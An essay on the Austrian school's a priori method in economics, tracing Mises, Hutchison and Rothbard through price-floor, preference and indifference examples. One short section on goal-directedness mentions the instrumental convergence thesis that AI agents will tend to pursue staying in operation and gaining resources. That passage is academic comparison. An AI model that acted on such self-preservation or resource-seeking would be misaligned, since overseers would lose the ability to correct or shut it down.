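# Austrian Praxeology and the Deduction of Economic Behavior, Compared with Deducing AI Behavior from Goal-Directedness

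## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Praxeology is a general theory of human action that the economist Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) made the foundation of economics. Mises started from one premise, that human beings act, using means to pursue ends they have chosen. He held that economists can deduce the laws of economics from this premise, much as a geometer deduces theorems from axioms, and that these laws need no test by observation. Most schools of economics reject that claim, and the argument over it goes back to the 1930s.

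Suppose milk sells for one euro a litre in some town, and at that price dairies bring 100 litres to market and households buy all of it. The town council then bans sales below 1.50 euros. Households now want only 70 litres, dairies bring 120 because the price is higher, and 50 litres go unsold. The numbers are only an illustration, but economists of nearly every school would expect a surplus. Mises wrote in *Human Action*, in the chapter *Interference with the Structure of Prices*, that under a minimum price some sellers cannot sell, although they would accept the legal price or even a lower one. One question in dispute is whether anyone has to look at a market to know this.

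Mises thought economists could not reasonably disagree about whether a decreed price has regular consequences, such as a price floor leaving milk unsold. To deny this, he thought, is to deny that economics exists. Terence Hutchison, the English economist who became his most persistent critic, would have asked what observation could ever show the claim about milk to be false. If none could, he would have said, the claim only spells out its own definitions and we learn nothing about milk from it. Both men could have predicted the surplus. They differed over what justifies the prediction, and over what an economist should conclude if a town with a price floor reported no unsold milk.

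### The people and the dates

The Austrian school is named for the Vienna economists who followed Carl Menger, whose *Principles of Economics* (1871) is considered its founding document. Its members explain prices and markets through individual choices, but they have never agreed on method. Linsbichler (2024), in *What Rothbard could have done but did not do*, points out that they vary widely in how far they accept a priori theory, and that some interpreters think Friedrich Hayek, the best known of them, changed his mind about it more than once. Mises left Vienna in 1934 and later taught for about twenty-five years at New York University, where he trained the American Murray Rothbard (1926–1995). According to Leeson and Boettke, in *Was Mises Right?*, Rothbard and others in the New York group thought the a priori method was what set the school apart, while several of Mises's earlier Vienna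 students tried to keep the economics and drop the method.

Hutchison (1912–2007) approached the dispute from the opposite side. He studied economics at Cambridge and then, as an occasional student in London, heard the philosopher Rudolf Carnap lecture. O'Brien's memoir *Terence Wilmot Hutchison* (2009) recounts how this led him to the journal of the Vienna Circle and from there to Karl Popper's book on the logic of science, which he read before any other English economist. The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a meaningful statement is either true by definition or testable by experience, a position called logical empiricism. The Circle did much of its work in Vienna while Mises was writing his first essays on method there.

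Mises collected those essays in a 1933 German book, later published in English as *Epistemological Problems of Economics*. Hutchison finished his book, *The Significance and Basic Postulates of Economic Theory*, while lecturing in Bonn, and Macmillan published it in 1938. It attacked apriorism in general, but his more immediate target in those years was Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics, whose *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) Rothbard would later call emphatically praxeological. In February 1940 Frank Knight, the leading economist at Chicago and no follower of Mises, answered Hutchison with a long, angry article that defended introspection as a source of economic knowledge. Hutchison, by then teaching in Baghdad, learned of the article a year late. He had no copy of his book there and wrote his 1941 reply from a typescript.

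*Human Action*, the full statement of praxeology, followed in 1949. In 1955 and 1956 Hutchison argued again, this time with Fritz Machlup, one of those former Vienna students, over whether economists must verify their assumptions. Rothbard complained in *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"* (1957) that nobody in that exchange had spoken for Mises. He wrote that praxeologists believe that the basic axioms of economics are absolutely true, that whatever follows from them by logic is therefore also absolutely true, that neither needs testing, and that the theorems could not be tested even if that were desirable. Neither Machlup nor Hutchison met this standard, since Machlup wanted to test a theory's conclusions and Hutchison wanted to check its assumptions too. Rothbard thought Hutchison's position was the better one, because Hutchison agreed that everything depends on getting the assumptions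 right.

The argument slowed after that but picked up again from 2017. Scheall (2017), in *What is extreme about Mises's extreme apriorism?*, objected to defenders who presented Mises as a moderate, and argued that Mises was extreme in how he justified his starting point. Linsbichler (2019), in *Austrian economics without extreme apriorism*, looked for a milder defense that recommends praxeology for its usefulness and does not rely on pure intuition. In 2021 the critic Lipski proposed going further and adding testable hypotheses to the axioms, but Linsbichler thinks the result is no longer praxeology. Long (2022), in a chapter called *Praxeology*, argued that many of the usual charges of dogmatism rest on a misunderstanding. López and Esfeld (2025), in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori*, made a new case for social science as a substantially a priori discipline, and a long critical appraisal,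 *Praxeology* (2025), appeared online that November. The method still has active users and opponents, and they argue in a vocabulary that comes largely from the philosophy of the 1930s.

### The vocabulary

A statement is empirical if people can know it only by observing particular events. For example, someone has to look in the fridge to find out whether there is milk in it. A statement is a priori if people can know it without relying on such observation, as they can know that three cartons less one leaves two. The distinction concerns what supports a statement and what could count against it, which Linsbichler stresses is separate from where the idea came from. A child may learn subtraction by moving cartons, but if she takes one from three and finds four left, she will suspect that she miscounted or that someone added cartons, rather than doubt the arithmetic.

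Admirers of Mises like to make the same point with geometry. *Mises on Mind and Method*, an introduction from the Mises Institute, uses the example of surveyors in ancient Egypt, who laid out right angles by forming a knotted rope into a triangle with sides of three, four and five units. They may have found this method by trial. The Greeks derived the result, and a modern teacher would establish the theorem by proof rather than by having the class measure triangles.

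Analytic and synthetic statements differ in what makes them true. "Every grandmother is a mother" is analytic because its truth follows from the meaning of the words. "Every grandmother in this village owns a telephone" is synthetic because its truth depends on facts about the village. Analytic statements are also a priori, meaning that we can know them without observation, since anyone who knows the language can see that they are true. Immanuel Kant thought that some synthetic statements are a priori too, so that we can know some things about the world without observing it, but the Vienna Circle rejected this. Most readers take Mises to have claimed that the premise that human beings act is both synthetic and a priori, though his writings leave room for other interpretations.

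A tautology is a statement that is true under all circumstances and therefore rules nothing out. "Either the train will be late or it won't" is always true, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to leave the house. Economists who accuse one another of tautology usually mean, more loosely, that a claim that looks like a discovery is true by definition. Such a claim need not be trivial. Linsbichler notes that the proof of an analytic truth can be highly intricate, and much of mathematics would be pointless if people could see every consequence of a definition at once.

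A statement is falsifiable if some conceivable observation would count against it. "The 8:15 train never leaves early" is falsifiable because one early departure would refute it. A falsifiable statement can still be true and pass every test.

Most economic laws come with the condition ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things being equal". If someone claims that an extra hour of revision raises exam marks, ceteris paribus, a student who revises for a week but sits the exam with flu and does badly doesn't disprove the claim. Some such condition is hard to avoid, since other things rarely stay equal. But if nobody lists the other things beforehand, any failure can be explained by adding to the list afterwards. According to O'Brien, Hutchison complained that the clause attached to economic laws was so broad that nobody could ever falsify them, and he wanted its contents stated openly.

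### Valid and sound

Much of the dispute also depends on the distinction between valid and sound deductions. A deduction is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. For example, "All shops in this town close on Sunday; the bakery is a shop in this town; so the bakery closes on Sunday" is valid. If the bakery in fact opens on Sunday, the deduction is still valid, but it is unsound because one of its premises is false.

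Rothbard relied on this pattern when he wrote that "if A implies B, and A is true, then B must also be true". Nobody in the dispute denies it. The disputed questions are which statements have gone into A and how anyone knows them.

The price of milk shows why this matters. Write D(p) for the amount that buyers want at price p, and S(p) for the amount that sellers offer. Let m be the market price, at which the two amounts match, so that S(m) = D(m), and let f be the legal minimum, which lies above m. Buyers want less at a higher price, so D(f) < D(m). Sellers offer at least as much at a higher price, so S(f) ≥ S(m). Putting these together gives

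S(f) ≥ S(m) = D(m) > D(f).

Sellers therefore offer more than buyers take, and the difference, S(f) − D(f), is the unsold milk. Rothbard noted in *Man, Economy, and State* that the surplus appears even if supply does not respond to price at all. Dairies that bring 100 litres to market whatever the price will still have 30 left unsold.

The deduction is valid, but applying it to a real town requires assuming that buyers there purchase less milk when its price rises, that the old price matched the amount offered with the amount buyers wanted, that no dairy gets round the law by giving away a loaf with every litre, and that the council did not hand out milk vouchers in the same week. None of these assumptions follows from the premise that human beings act, even if that premise is certain.

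Mises knew that his laws hold only under certain conditions. In the same chapter on price controls, he allowed that a legal maximum price, which normally shrinks supply, can lead a monopolist to produce and sell more if it is set between the competitive price and the monopoly price. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, a late book, he separated what praxeology proves about indirect exchange (trade through an intermediate good such as money) from the question of whether a given transaction was an indirect exchange, which experience has to settle.

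Linsbichler puts the point in logical form. Take the axiom as known a priori, add two auxiliary hypotheses, H1 and H2, and a statement T about what the people concerned want and believe, and derive a conclusion X. What the economist then knows a priori is at best the conditional

(H1 and H2 and T) → X.

She does not know X itself a priori, because the hypotheses and the statement about wants are empirical claims. Rothbard accepted that economics needs a few postulates besides the axiom, but thought them so obviously true that no one would seriously propose to test them. Much of his disagreement with his critics is about how many such postulates a given law requires and whether they are as obviously true as he believed.

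### Goal-directedness and the comparison with AI

The other argument also starts from goal-directedness, but in AI systems rather than people. An agent is goal-directed if it selects its behavior because that behavior leads to some outcome. A cat that finds its way round a fence to reach a bird is goal-directed, unlike a ball that stops when it hits the fence. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. Some AI safety researchers use this thesis to predict from goal-directedness how advanced AI systems will behave, and they first did so before such systems existed.

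The economic dispute is a useful precedent because economists also started from a very general premise about agents and reasoned from it to conclusions that mattered a great deal for policy. They have argued for more than ninety years about what kind of statement the premise is, how much follows from it without further assumptions, and whether any observation could count against the conclusions. People who argue about AI face the same questions, often without using the older terms for them. No published work appears to compare the two arguments in any detail.

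## Mises: economic laws as the logic of action

Mises started from the fact that all of his readers act. He thought that an economist who reflected carefully enough on what it is to act could work out the laws of economics from there. *Human Action* (Mises, 1949) makes this case most fully. It defines action in the first chapter, defends his method in the second, and then begins to draw out the consequences.

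### The axiom and its three conditions

The first chapter, which Mises Daily's *Acting Man* reproduces, opens with the sentence "Human action is purposeful behavior." The opposite of action is a reflex. When a man swallows poison, his organs begin to fight it whether he wants them to or not, which Mises calls a mere reaction. If the man then takes an antidote, he acts. Mises treats behavior as action if the person could control it, so idleness counts too. Someone who stays in an armchair while rain comes in through a window he could shut is acting, but only wishing that the rain would stop is not action.

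According to Mises, a person acts only if she feels some uneasiness, imagines a state of affairs that would suit her better, and expects that her own behavior can bring it about or at least ease the uneasiness. For example, suppose a dairy farmer finds her cows on the road because a fence has come down. She won't mend the fence if she doesn't care where the cows are, cannot picture a better arrangement, or is convinced that no fence will hold them.

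Mises uses "uneasiness" as a technical term and assumes almost nothing about what causes it. Some people feel it mainly over their own comfort, others over the troubles of strangers or the state of their souls. He calls the proposition that people always aim at happiness a tautology, because he uses "happiness" for whatever a person aims at. So the axiom does not imply that people are selfish or that they want as much money as possible. Mises rejected the idea that economists study an "economic man" who cares only for profit. He wanted to explain the prices people really pay, whatever their motives.

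Mises also held that action is always rational, by which he meant only that people use means they believe will achieve their ends. Doctors who treated cancer a hundred years earlier with methods that were later abandoned were badly informed, but they believed those methods would cure their patients. A peasant who wants a good harvest acts whether he buys fertilizer, goes on a pilgrimage or performs a magic rite. Critics who pointed to ignorance, superstition or the unconscious therefore did not trouble Mises, since his axiom denied none of these.

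Mises sometimes claimed more than follows from his definition of action as purposeful behavior. To show that people in a rage still weigh ends against means, he wrote that the threat of severe punishment deters even them, and that lighter sentences for crimes of passion encourage such crimes. That may be true, but how strongly angry people respond to penalties can't be deduced from the definition.

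Two concessions in the first chapter make Mises's position more moderate than its reputation. He leaves open whether scientists will one day explain thoughts and choices by physical causes, but says that until they can, economists have to take action as an "ultimate given", a fact they cannot trace back any further. He also admits that he cannot prove conclusively that other people's minds work as his does. He replies that treating other people as acting beings has worked well in daily life and in science, whereas nobody has got far by treating them as physical objects. This appeal to what works is surprising, because Mises was so hostile to testing theories by their results. He adds that a critic who tries to convince him by argument is already assuming that they share a logic.

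### What one action contains

Mises thought that the concept of action contains other concepts, and that the economist's first task is to identify them. The Mises Institute introduction to his method suggests supposing that something is missing and asking whether action still makes sense without it. Mises does much of this work in the fourth chapter of *Human Action*, and the example of the farmer's fence is enough to illustrate most of it.

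Her end, strictly speaking, is relief from her worry about the cows. Having them back in the field is an intermediate end, which she wants for the sake of that relief. Her means are posts, wire, a hammer and her morning. Mises insists that nature contains only things, not means. A fallen oak becomes a means when somebody plans to cut posts from it. The plan does not have to be sensible. Mandrake root had a price as long as people believed it could heal, although later doctors considered its powers a fable. To explain what people pay for mandrake, an economist has to ask what the buyers think it does.

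The value of the means comes from the value of the end. The farmer values the posts because she values the fence, and the fence because she wants to keep the cows and sell their milk. Mises calls things that satisfy a want directly, such as a glass of milk, "goods of the first order". He calls the cows, the fence and the posts "goods of higher orders". He later uses this to argue that the prices of labor, land and machinery depend on what consumers will pay for the final product.

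Her means are also scarce. If posts were as plentiful as air and stood wherever she wanted them, she would not have to do anything about them. Mises concludes that people act with regard to something only when there is too little of it for everything they would like to do with it.

The farmer has to choose because the posts are scarce, and she had meant to use the same timber to mend the shed roof. Let a be the mended fence and b the dry shed, and let a ≻ b mean that she ranks a above b. By mending the fence, she shows that a ≻ b at that moment. The cost of the fence is the value she places on the dry shed she gives up, not what she paid for the timber. Mises calls her action an exchange, even though no other person is involved, because she gives up one state of affairs for another that she prefers. Her profit is the gain in satisfaction. She expects a profit whenever she acts, or she would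 have done something else, but she may be wrong. If the cows break through again that evening and rain ruins the hay in the shed, she is worse off than before and has made a loss.

According to Mises, people can rank their preferences but not measure them. The farmer can tell that she would rather have the fence than the roof, but there is no fact about whether she wants it two or three times as much. People can add and subtract sums of money, so a business can calculate its profit in euros, but only where there are money prices. In a passage reproduced by Mises Daily, Mises complained that earlier economists had mistaken such calculation for a feature of all action, when it is possible only under special conditions.

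He is equally strict about where the ranking exists. It shows itself only in what a person does, and he denies that it exists apart from her behavior. This gives him an answer to a well-known objection. Suppose that the farmer picks a over b on Monday, b over c on Tuesday and c over a on Wednesday. If she had one fixed ranking, a ≻ b and b ≻ c would imply a ≻ c, so the choice on Wednesday looks irrational. Mises replies in the fifth chapter that no two actions of one person happen at the same time. With the days attached, the choices are

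a ≻ b (Monday), b ≻ c (Tuesday), c ≻ a (Wednesday),

and these contradict one another only if her ranking stayed the same all week. Mises concludes that it changed. He even considers a person who chooses erratically just to prove him wrong, and answers that this person too has an end, the refutation of praxeology, and has picked an unsuitable means.

The reply succeeds against the objection that odd choices disprove the axiom, but it also shows how little we can learn from the axiom about any particular person. Mises can fit a ranking to whatever the farmer did from Monday to Wednesday, so he cannot use the ranking to predict what she will do on Thursday.

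Mises thought that nobody can conceive of action outside time, because anyone who acts distinguishes the time before the action, the time it takes and the time after it, and tries to make the future better than it would otherwise be. He added that a person who is not immortal and forever young would have to economize time even in Cockaigne, the legendary land where food and drink take no effort, because she could not enjoy every pleasure at once.

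In *Epistemological Problems of Economics*, his earlier book on method, Mises wrote that only dissatisfaction and the possibility of relieving it belong strictly to the concept of action. In the same passage, reprinted in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, he called it an empirical fact that people grow old and die, and so cannot be indifferent to the passage of time. He could imagine immortal beings who act. The two books are easier to reconcile if we separate the order of events from the shortage of time. Even an immortal farmer must mend the fence before the cows are safe behind it, but she never runs short of time. The shortage depends on something people know from experience, so Mises's system relies on an empirical fact from very early on, as he knew. Economists dispute whether people must also prefer a satisfaction sooner rather than later, and how far diminishing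 returns and marginal utility follow from the axiom.

Mises argues in the sixth chapter that the concept of action already includes uncertainty. He allows that unchanging laws may determine everything that happens, but says the future is still hidden from the person who acts. He reasons that someone who knew the whole future would have nothing left to decide. This is true if she also knew her own future choices. But a farmer who knew for certain what would follow from mending the fence and from leaving it would still have to pick one. So action seems to require less uncertainty than Mises claimed.

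### Why the record cannot test the theory

This reasoning uses no market data, and Mises had several reasons for thinking that such data could not correct it. Suppose the council in the town with a minimum price for milk reports no unsold milk at the end of the year. A physicist would repeat the experiment and change one thing at a time, but nobody can do this with a town. While the price floor was in force, wages rose, a dairy closed, a new school began serving breakfast and the summer was hot. Any of these could have used up the surplus or prevented it. The year's figures show the combined effect of everything that happened, so an economist needs a theory to work out what the price floor contributed.

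Mises thought that this holds for all historical evidence, including statistics, which he considered a kind of history. Laws confirmed by experiments limit how scientists can explain a natural event. Historians have no such experiments, so somebody can always make up an explanation that fits. Mises thought that praxeology supplies the missing limit. Historians already depend on other sciences in this way. A Chinese chronicler could once report that the emperor's sin had caused a drought and his repentance had ended it, but a modern historian rejects the story because of what she knows about the weather. Mises argued that an economic historian likewise needs economic theory to tell which facts are relevant to a price.

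Mises applied this rule even when it went against his own interest. He was one of the best-known opponents of socialism, and he observed that only nations with private ownership of the means of production had so far become at all rich. Yet he wrote that nobody would take this as an incontestable refutation of socialist theories. He argued against socialism instead by deducing what planners could not calculate without market prices.

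Mises also argues that human action has no constant numerical relations outside fields such as technology. An engineer can work out how thick a steel plate must be to stop a rifle bullet at 300 yards, because the relation between thickness and resistance is constant. But a statistician who finds that the supply of potatoes in Atlantis rose by 10 per cent and the price fell by 8 per cent has learned only what happened there on one occasion. He cannot infer the effect of a larger potato crop in another country or another year. Mises thought that better methods would not help, because there was no constant to measure. His theory could therefore never produce the figures of 100, 70 and 120 litres in the milk price example. It gives at most the direction, which is that some milk goes unsold.

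Businesses still need figures, and Mises says they get them by the method historians use, which he calls understanding. Historians judge how much each cause contributed to an event, and two honest historians who agree on every document may still judge differently. Anyone who plans ahead does the same, looking into the future "with the eyes of a historian". A dairy deciding how many litres to bring on Saturday has to judge what its customers will buy. Mises's laws cannot replace this judgment, and he did not offer them as forecasts.

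These arguments support each other less than they may seem to. The absence of constants is a reason to distrust an economist who predicts that prices will fall by exactly 8 per cent, but not a reason to avoid checking whether they fell at all. Mises's laws are about direction, so his claim that nobody can check them rests on the other argument, that nobody can isolate a cause in human affairs. That argument is convincing for a single town in a single year. To extend it to all possible evidence, Mises needs his flat statement that laboratory experiments on human action are impossible, which is itself a claim about what researchers can arrange.

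He had a deeper reason for thinking that experience comes too late. Someone with no idea of a medium of exchange would see a coin as a round piece of metal, and someone with no idea of buying would see a market stall as people moving objects about. Mises says we have to interpret people's movements as purposeful to observe a sale at all. We therefore use the concept of action before we collect any facts about it, so it would be odd to look to those facts to find out whether people act.

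Mises's best argument for the action axiom is that every table of prices presupposes buyers and sellers with purposes. He is right about that, but the argument only establishes that we need certain concepts to describe a sale. A statistician must have the idea of a price before she can record one, but she does not need to believe that people always buy less when the price goes up, and she may find a town where they don't.

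### Pythagoras and the concept of money

In the second chapter, Mises concedes that a priori reasoning can produce only tautologies and analytic judgments, so whatever an economist deduces was already in her premises. A few pages earlier, he had attacked philosophers who describe logic, mathematics and praxeology as mere tautologies. He accepts that they are tautologies and objects only to the word "mere".

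His reply is Pythagoras's theorem. According to Mises, the theorem is already contained in the concept of a right-angled triangle, and yet nobody would say that we learn nothing from it. The proof shows what he means. Take four copies of a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c, and put them in the corners of a square whose sides have length a + b. They leave a tilted square of side c uncovered in the middle. The area of the large square is (a + b)², and it is also the area of the four triangles plus the middle, so

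(a + b)² = 4 × ½ab + c².

Multiplying out gives a² + 2ab + b² = 2ab + c², so a² + b² = c². A pupil can know what a right angle is and still be surprised by the result, because reaching it takes several steps she has never taken.

Mises says the same about money. He thinks the concept of money already contains all the theorems of monetary theory, including the quantity theory, which connects the amount of money in an economy with the level of prices. The theorems were still hard to find, as a long line of failed attempts shows. He cannot have meant the version of the quantity theory in which 10 per cent more money raises all prices by 10 per cent, because later in the same chapter he says that modern economists have refuted it. He must have meant something weaker, probably that more money makes each unit buy less than it otherwise would.

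The comparison with geometry answers the complaint that deduction is useless, but it does not show that a deduced law is true of the world. Mises knew this, and he quotes Albert Einstein's remark that the theorems of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality, and do not refer to reality as far as they are certain. A surveyor with a perfect proof still has to check whether a particular field's corner is a right angle. If economics were like geometry in this respect too, Mises could not know without observation that his system fits the milk trade.

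Mises answers that economics differs from geometry in this respect, and his whole claim to certainty depends on this answer. Fields and triangles are outside the mind, so the mathematician's ideas may or may not fit them. Human action, according to Mises, comes from the same source as human reasoning. To act is to apply reason to getting what one wants, and the economist who reflects on action knows it from the inside because she acts herself. Her theorems therefore hold with full certainty for real actions as well as imagined ones. For the same reason, Mises rejects the view, which he associates with Henri Poincaré, that economists adopt their premises by convention. He holds that praxeology begins with reflection on the essence of action, not with a choice of axioms.

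Even if we grant all of this, it covers only what is true of every action. A farmer may know from the inside that choosing the fence means giving up the roof, but not how her customers will respond to a price of 1.50 euros. Mises says something close to this in the sixth chapter, where he writes that complete certainty exists only within the deductive system and that we can reach at most probability about reality. This seems to contradict the claim that the theorems hold with full certainty for real actions. He may have meant that a theorem is certain wherever its conditions hold, but that nobody can be certain what will happen in a given town next year.

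### The disutility of labor

Mises's example of a condition that does not come from the axiom is the disutility of labor, meaning that people find work a burden and, other things being equal, prefer free time. He says this is not a priori, because we can imagine without contradiction a world in which work causes no uneasiness, and we can reason about what would happen there. People in that world would never turn down extra pay for a free afternoon. People in our world often do, and only theorems that assume the burden of labor help us understand why.

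Mises gives experience a limited role, which is to direct the economist's curiosity. In principle she could deduce what follows from every thinkable set of conditions. But Mises says that science is for knowing reality and is not "mental gymnastics", so she works out the cases that exist, some that might come to exist, and some imaginary ones that help her understand the real ones. Once she has chosen a case, she proceeds by logic alone. The earlier book lists the cases in order. The laws of value hold wherever a person acts, even on a desert island. The laws of money hold wherever people trade through a medium of exchange, and the laws of credit hold wherever banks create money substitutes beyond what they hold in reserve. Mises thought it pointless to describe the laws of money as true only for certain periods of history. He said they are always true but have nothing to apply to where nobody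 uses money.

He also denied that we can observe the disutility of labor directly. We might see a farmhand turn down a Sunday shift at double pay, but to conclude that he values his leisure, we need to interpret this as a choice with an end and a cost, and the ideas of choice and cost come from the theory. This is a fair point about how people learn such facts, but it doesn't make the facts a priori, and Mises did not claim that it did. If the farmhand's sister would happily play the trumpet all Sunday for nothing, reflecting on the concept of action won't show that she is unusual.

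The burden of labor is thus one of the empirical hypotheses in Linsbichler's conditional. Mises thought this did not affect the aprioristic character of economics, and he was right as far as the deduction goes. He also admitted that economists mix theory with the interpretation of events, often on the same page, and he called this procedure "logically somewhat strange". He thought its usefulness justified it, but warned that it had often misled careless writers.

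### What would count as a mistake

Mises says that a reader must accept the conclusion of a chain of praxeological reasoning unless he can find a logical error in it. He cannot reject it on the basis of documents from ancient Rome or last year's prices. If a historian claims to have found a time and place where an economic law did not hold, Mises replies that complex events cannot disprove a theorem. In the town with no unsold milk, Mises would have looked for something the council left out of its report, such as dairies giving away a loaf with every litre.

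A critic can also point out that a law's conditions are missing in a particular case. Mises readily accepts this but does not count it as an objection to the law, although it may be a serious objection to an economist who applied the law to that case.

Mises was certain of his method, but not of everything that economists produce with it. "Man is not infallible", he writes, and nobody can ever be absolutely sure that what he takes for certain truth is not an error. He had good reason to say so, since he believed that many able economists before him had reasoned badly about value and money. He recommends tracing each theorem back to the category of action and examining every inference and assumption on the way. He calls this the most effective way of avoiding mistakes, but does not promise that it will prevent them. Some of the assumptions are like the disutility of labor, and to examine those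 an economist has to find out how people in fact behave.

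## Rothbard: a few added premises and bolder conclusions

Mises told economists to examine every assumption in their deductions, but he did not list the assumptions. Murray Rothbard tried to supply the list in his 1957 article *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"*. By his definition, a praxeologist considers the premises and theorems of economics absolutely true and in no need of testing. That position requires great confidence in the premises, so Rothbard spent most of the article explaining what they are and how he knows them.

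Rothbard explained his confidence by contrasting economics with physics. Physicists can isolate facts in the laboratory but can only guess at the laws behind them, so they test those laws by their consequences. They may even start from an assumption they know is false, such as the absence of friction. Like Mises, Rothbard held that economists can't isolate the facts but know their premises directly. A false premise that might be useful in physics would therefore ruin an economic theory, since no later test could correct it.

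### The list of premises

Rothbard started from one fundamental axiom, that human beings act, and added four "subsidiary postulates", which he called empirical. The most general is that resources such as land, materials and people's abilities are not all alike. He thought the division of labor and the market follow from this. The next is that leisure is a consumer good, meaning that people value free time for its own sake. This postulate is close to Mises's disutility of labor, and Rothbard thought most of economics could do without it.

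The other two postulates only mark off the cases an economist wants to study. One is that people trade through a medium such as money, and the other is that firms aim at the largest possible money profit. Rothbard compared laws that depend on such conditions to the law that an unsupported apple falls to the ground, which is always true but applies only when somebody drops an apple. He thought that deciding whether the conditions hold in a given case was "simplicity itself". That is true of money, since any visitor can see whether a town uses it, but less true of profit, since a visitor can't see what a dairy owner is aiming at.

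Because variety of resources and the value of leisure seemed obvious to Rothbard, he concluded that nobody could falsify them in practice. But a claim can be obvious and still falsifiable. "Cows eat grass" is too obvious to need a study, yet we can easily say what would count against it. We could test the leisure postulate by offering farmhands more pay for Sunday work and seeing whether any of them ever prefers the free day. If none ever did, the postulate would be false. Theorems that depend on it can be very certain, as "cows eat grass" is, but not in the way that a theorem of geometry is.

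Rothbard gave the action axiom a higher status than the premise that resources vary. He wrote that we can imagine a world in which resources are all alike, but not one in which human beings exist and do not act. Mises, following Kant, had called the axiom a law of thought. Rothbard followed Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and called it a law of reality. In this tradition, people can learn from experience what a thing essentially is, and then see that it could not be otherwise. So Rothbard was willing to call the axiom "empirical", although he knew that no modern empiricist would use the word that way.

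Rothbard kept the label a priori for practical purposes because, he argued, nobody can conceive of the axiom being false, though it is about the world. He also argued that the economist knows it before she studies any historical event, and that its evidence is "reflective rather than physical", because people find it in their own inner experience. But he doubted that the labels were worth much, because even two Thomist philosophers, Frederick Copleston and John Toohey, differed on whether to classify self-evident truths as a priori or a posteriori.

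Rothbard's appeal to inner experience matters for the rest of his system. He accepts a farmer's awareness of wanting things and trying to get them as evidence that she acts, but he rejects the same kind of evidence about what people want.

### The entrepreneur and his nephew

Terence Hutchison and Fritz Machlup, whose exchange had prompted the article, both thought that economics depends on the assumption that firms maximize money profit. Rothbard disagreed. He imagined an entrepreneur who knowingly accepts lower profits to give a good job to a "ne'er-do-well nephew". He argued that this case poses no problem for praxeology, because the axiom implies only that a firm maximizes its *psychic* profit, which includes everything its owner cares about.

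Suppose a dairy owner would make 80,000 euros a year with a competent manager and makes 65,000 with his nephew. By keeping the nephew, he shows that

(65,000 euros and a nephew with a job) ≻ (80,000 euros and a nephew without one).

If he had sacked the nephew, we would reverse the ranking of the two options and again say that he had maximized his psychic profit. The claim fits both decisions, so an economist who knew only that the owner maximizes psychic profit could not have predicted his choice.

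Hutchison had called such laws disguised definitions, under which people maximize whatever they maximize. Rothbard replied that utility has no particular content because economics is about the fact that a man has ends, not about which ends he has. He is right that having ends is a real fact about the dairy owner, since a stone has none. But "maximizes" adds only that the owner ranked the option he chose above the ones he rejected.

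The postulate about money profit does rule something out, since it implies that the nephew loses his job. In this case it is false, and Rothbard said that the theories built on it then don't apply. He defended the postulate as useful because "enough entrepreneurs follow monetary aims enough of the time." It takes observation to find out how many are enough and whether the dairies in a particular town follow monetary aims.

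### Preferences that nobody acts on

A year earlier, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), Rothbard had given the name "demonstrated preference" to Mises's view that a person's ranking exists only in what she does. If a man spends an hour at a concert instead of a movie, we can deduce that he ranked the concert higher. If he pays five dollars for a shirt, he preferred buying it to anything else he could have done with the money.

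Rothbard would have liked the phrase "revealed preference", but the American economist Paul Samuelson had already used it for a different idea. Samuelson assumed that a person's ranking stays the same for some time, so an observer can work it out from many choices. Rothbard, like Mises, saw no reason why the ranking should stay the same from one moment to the next. He also rejected questionnaires, because people answer differently when nothing depends on the answer, and some lie.

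Most economists accept that choices are good evidence of preferences, but Rothbard held that economists must ignore any preference that no choice has demonstrated. His boldest conclusions depend on this prohibition, which is hard to follow, even for him. Lionel Robbins once said that his preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein was much weaker than his preference for a Holbein over a Munnings, and he worried that this implied preferences could be measured. Rothbard answered in *Utility Theory*, a later part of the essay, that we need only rank sums of money along with the paintings. A person might be willing to pay 10,000 dollars for the Rembrandt, 8,000 for the Holbein and 20 for the Munnings.

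But a purchase rarely shows the most a buyer would have paid. If the dealer asks 7,000 dollars for the Rembrandt, the sale demonstrates only that the buyer ranked it above 7,000 dollars. He never had to choose between the painting and 10,000 dollars. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes the general point in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations* (1999). He notes that in a competitive market his choices reveal what he would buy at the market price but not at other prices, which he knows by introspection. He also knows that he wants ice cream right now, but he cannot demonstrate it, because by the time he finds a seller the moment has passed.

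The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a similar objection to the Austrian idea of cost in Nozick (1977), *On Austrian methodology*. As Caplan summarizes it, costs, as Mises and Rothbard define them, are preferences that nobody reveals in action. Suppose that the farmer with too little timber could mend the fence (a), mend the shed roof (b) or sell the timber (c). She mends the fence, which demonstrates that a ≻ b and a ≻ c. The cost of mending the fence is whichever of the other two options she ranked higher, but her choice doesn't show which one that was. If economists must ignore undemonstrated preferences, they can't say what mending the fence cost her, even though Mises considered cost part of every action.

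### Can anyone be indifferent?

Rothbard also concluded from demonstrated preference that economists should give up the idea of indifference. Most economists assume that a shopper may rank two baskets of goods equally, and they draw curves through the baskets she ranks the same. Rothbard argued that every action is a choice and every choice demonstrates a preference, so no action can demonstrate indifference. If a man doesn't care whether he uses 5.1 or 5.2 ounces of butter, he will never act on the difference.

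Defenders of indifference often cite the fable of Buridan's ass, which stands hungry between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it cannot choose. Rothbard answered that starving is a third option, which the ass surely ranks below both bales. A sensible ass or man would toss a coin, and Rothbard claimed that the toss "has enabled him to establish a preference".

Rothbard is right that the ass would eat, but the natural explanation for tossing a coin over two bales is that the chooser doesn't mind which one he gets. Caplan says he picks one color of sweater knowing he would have been happy to let a coin decide. Someone who sees him take the green sweater can't tell whether he preferred it to the blue one or was indifferent between them.

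Caplan also uses one of Mises's favorite lessons against Rothbard. Mises used to tell his students about rush hour at Grand Central Station. An observer who recorded only movements would see people rushing back and forth at certain times of day, but would miss that they were going to work and coming home. Caplan agrees, and adds that there is likewise more to a person's preferences than her actions. Rothbard could hardly object to introspection as such, since the action axiom rests on it.

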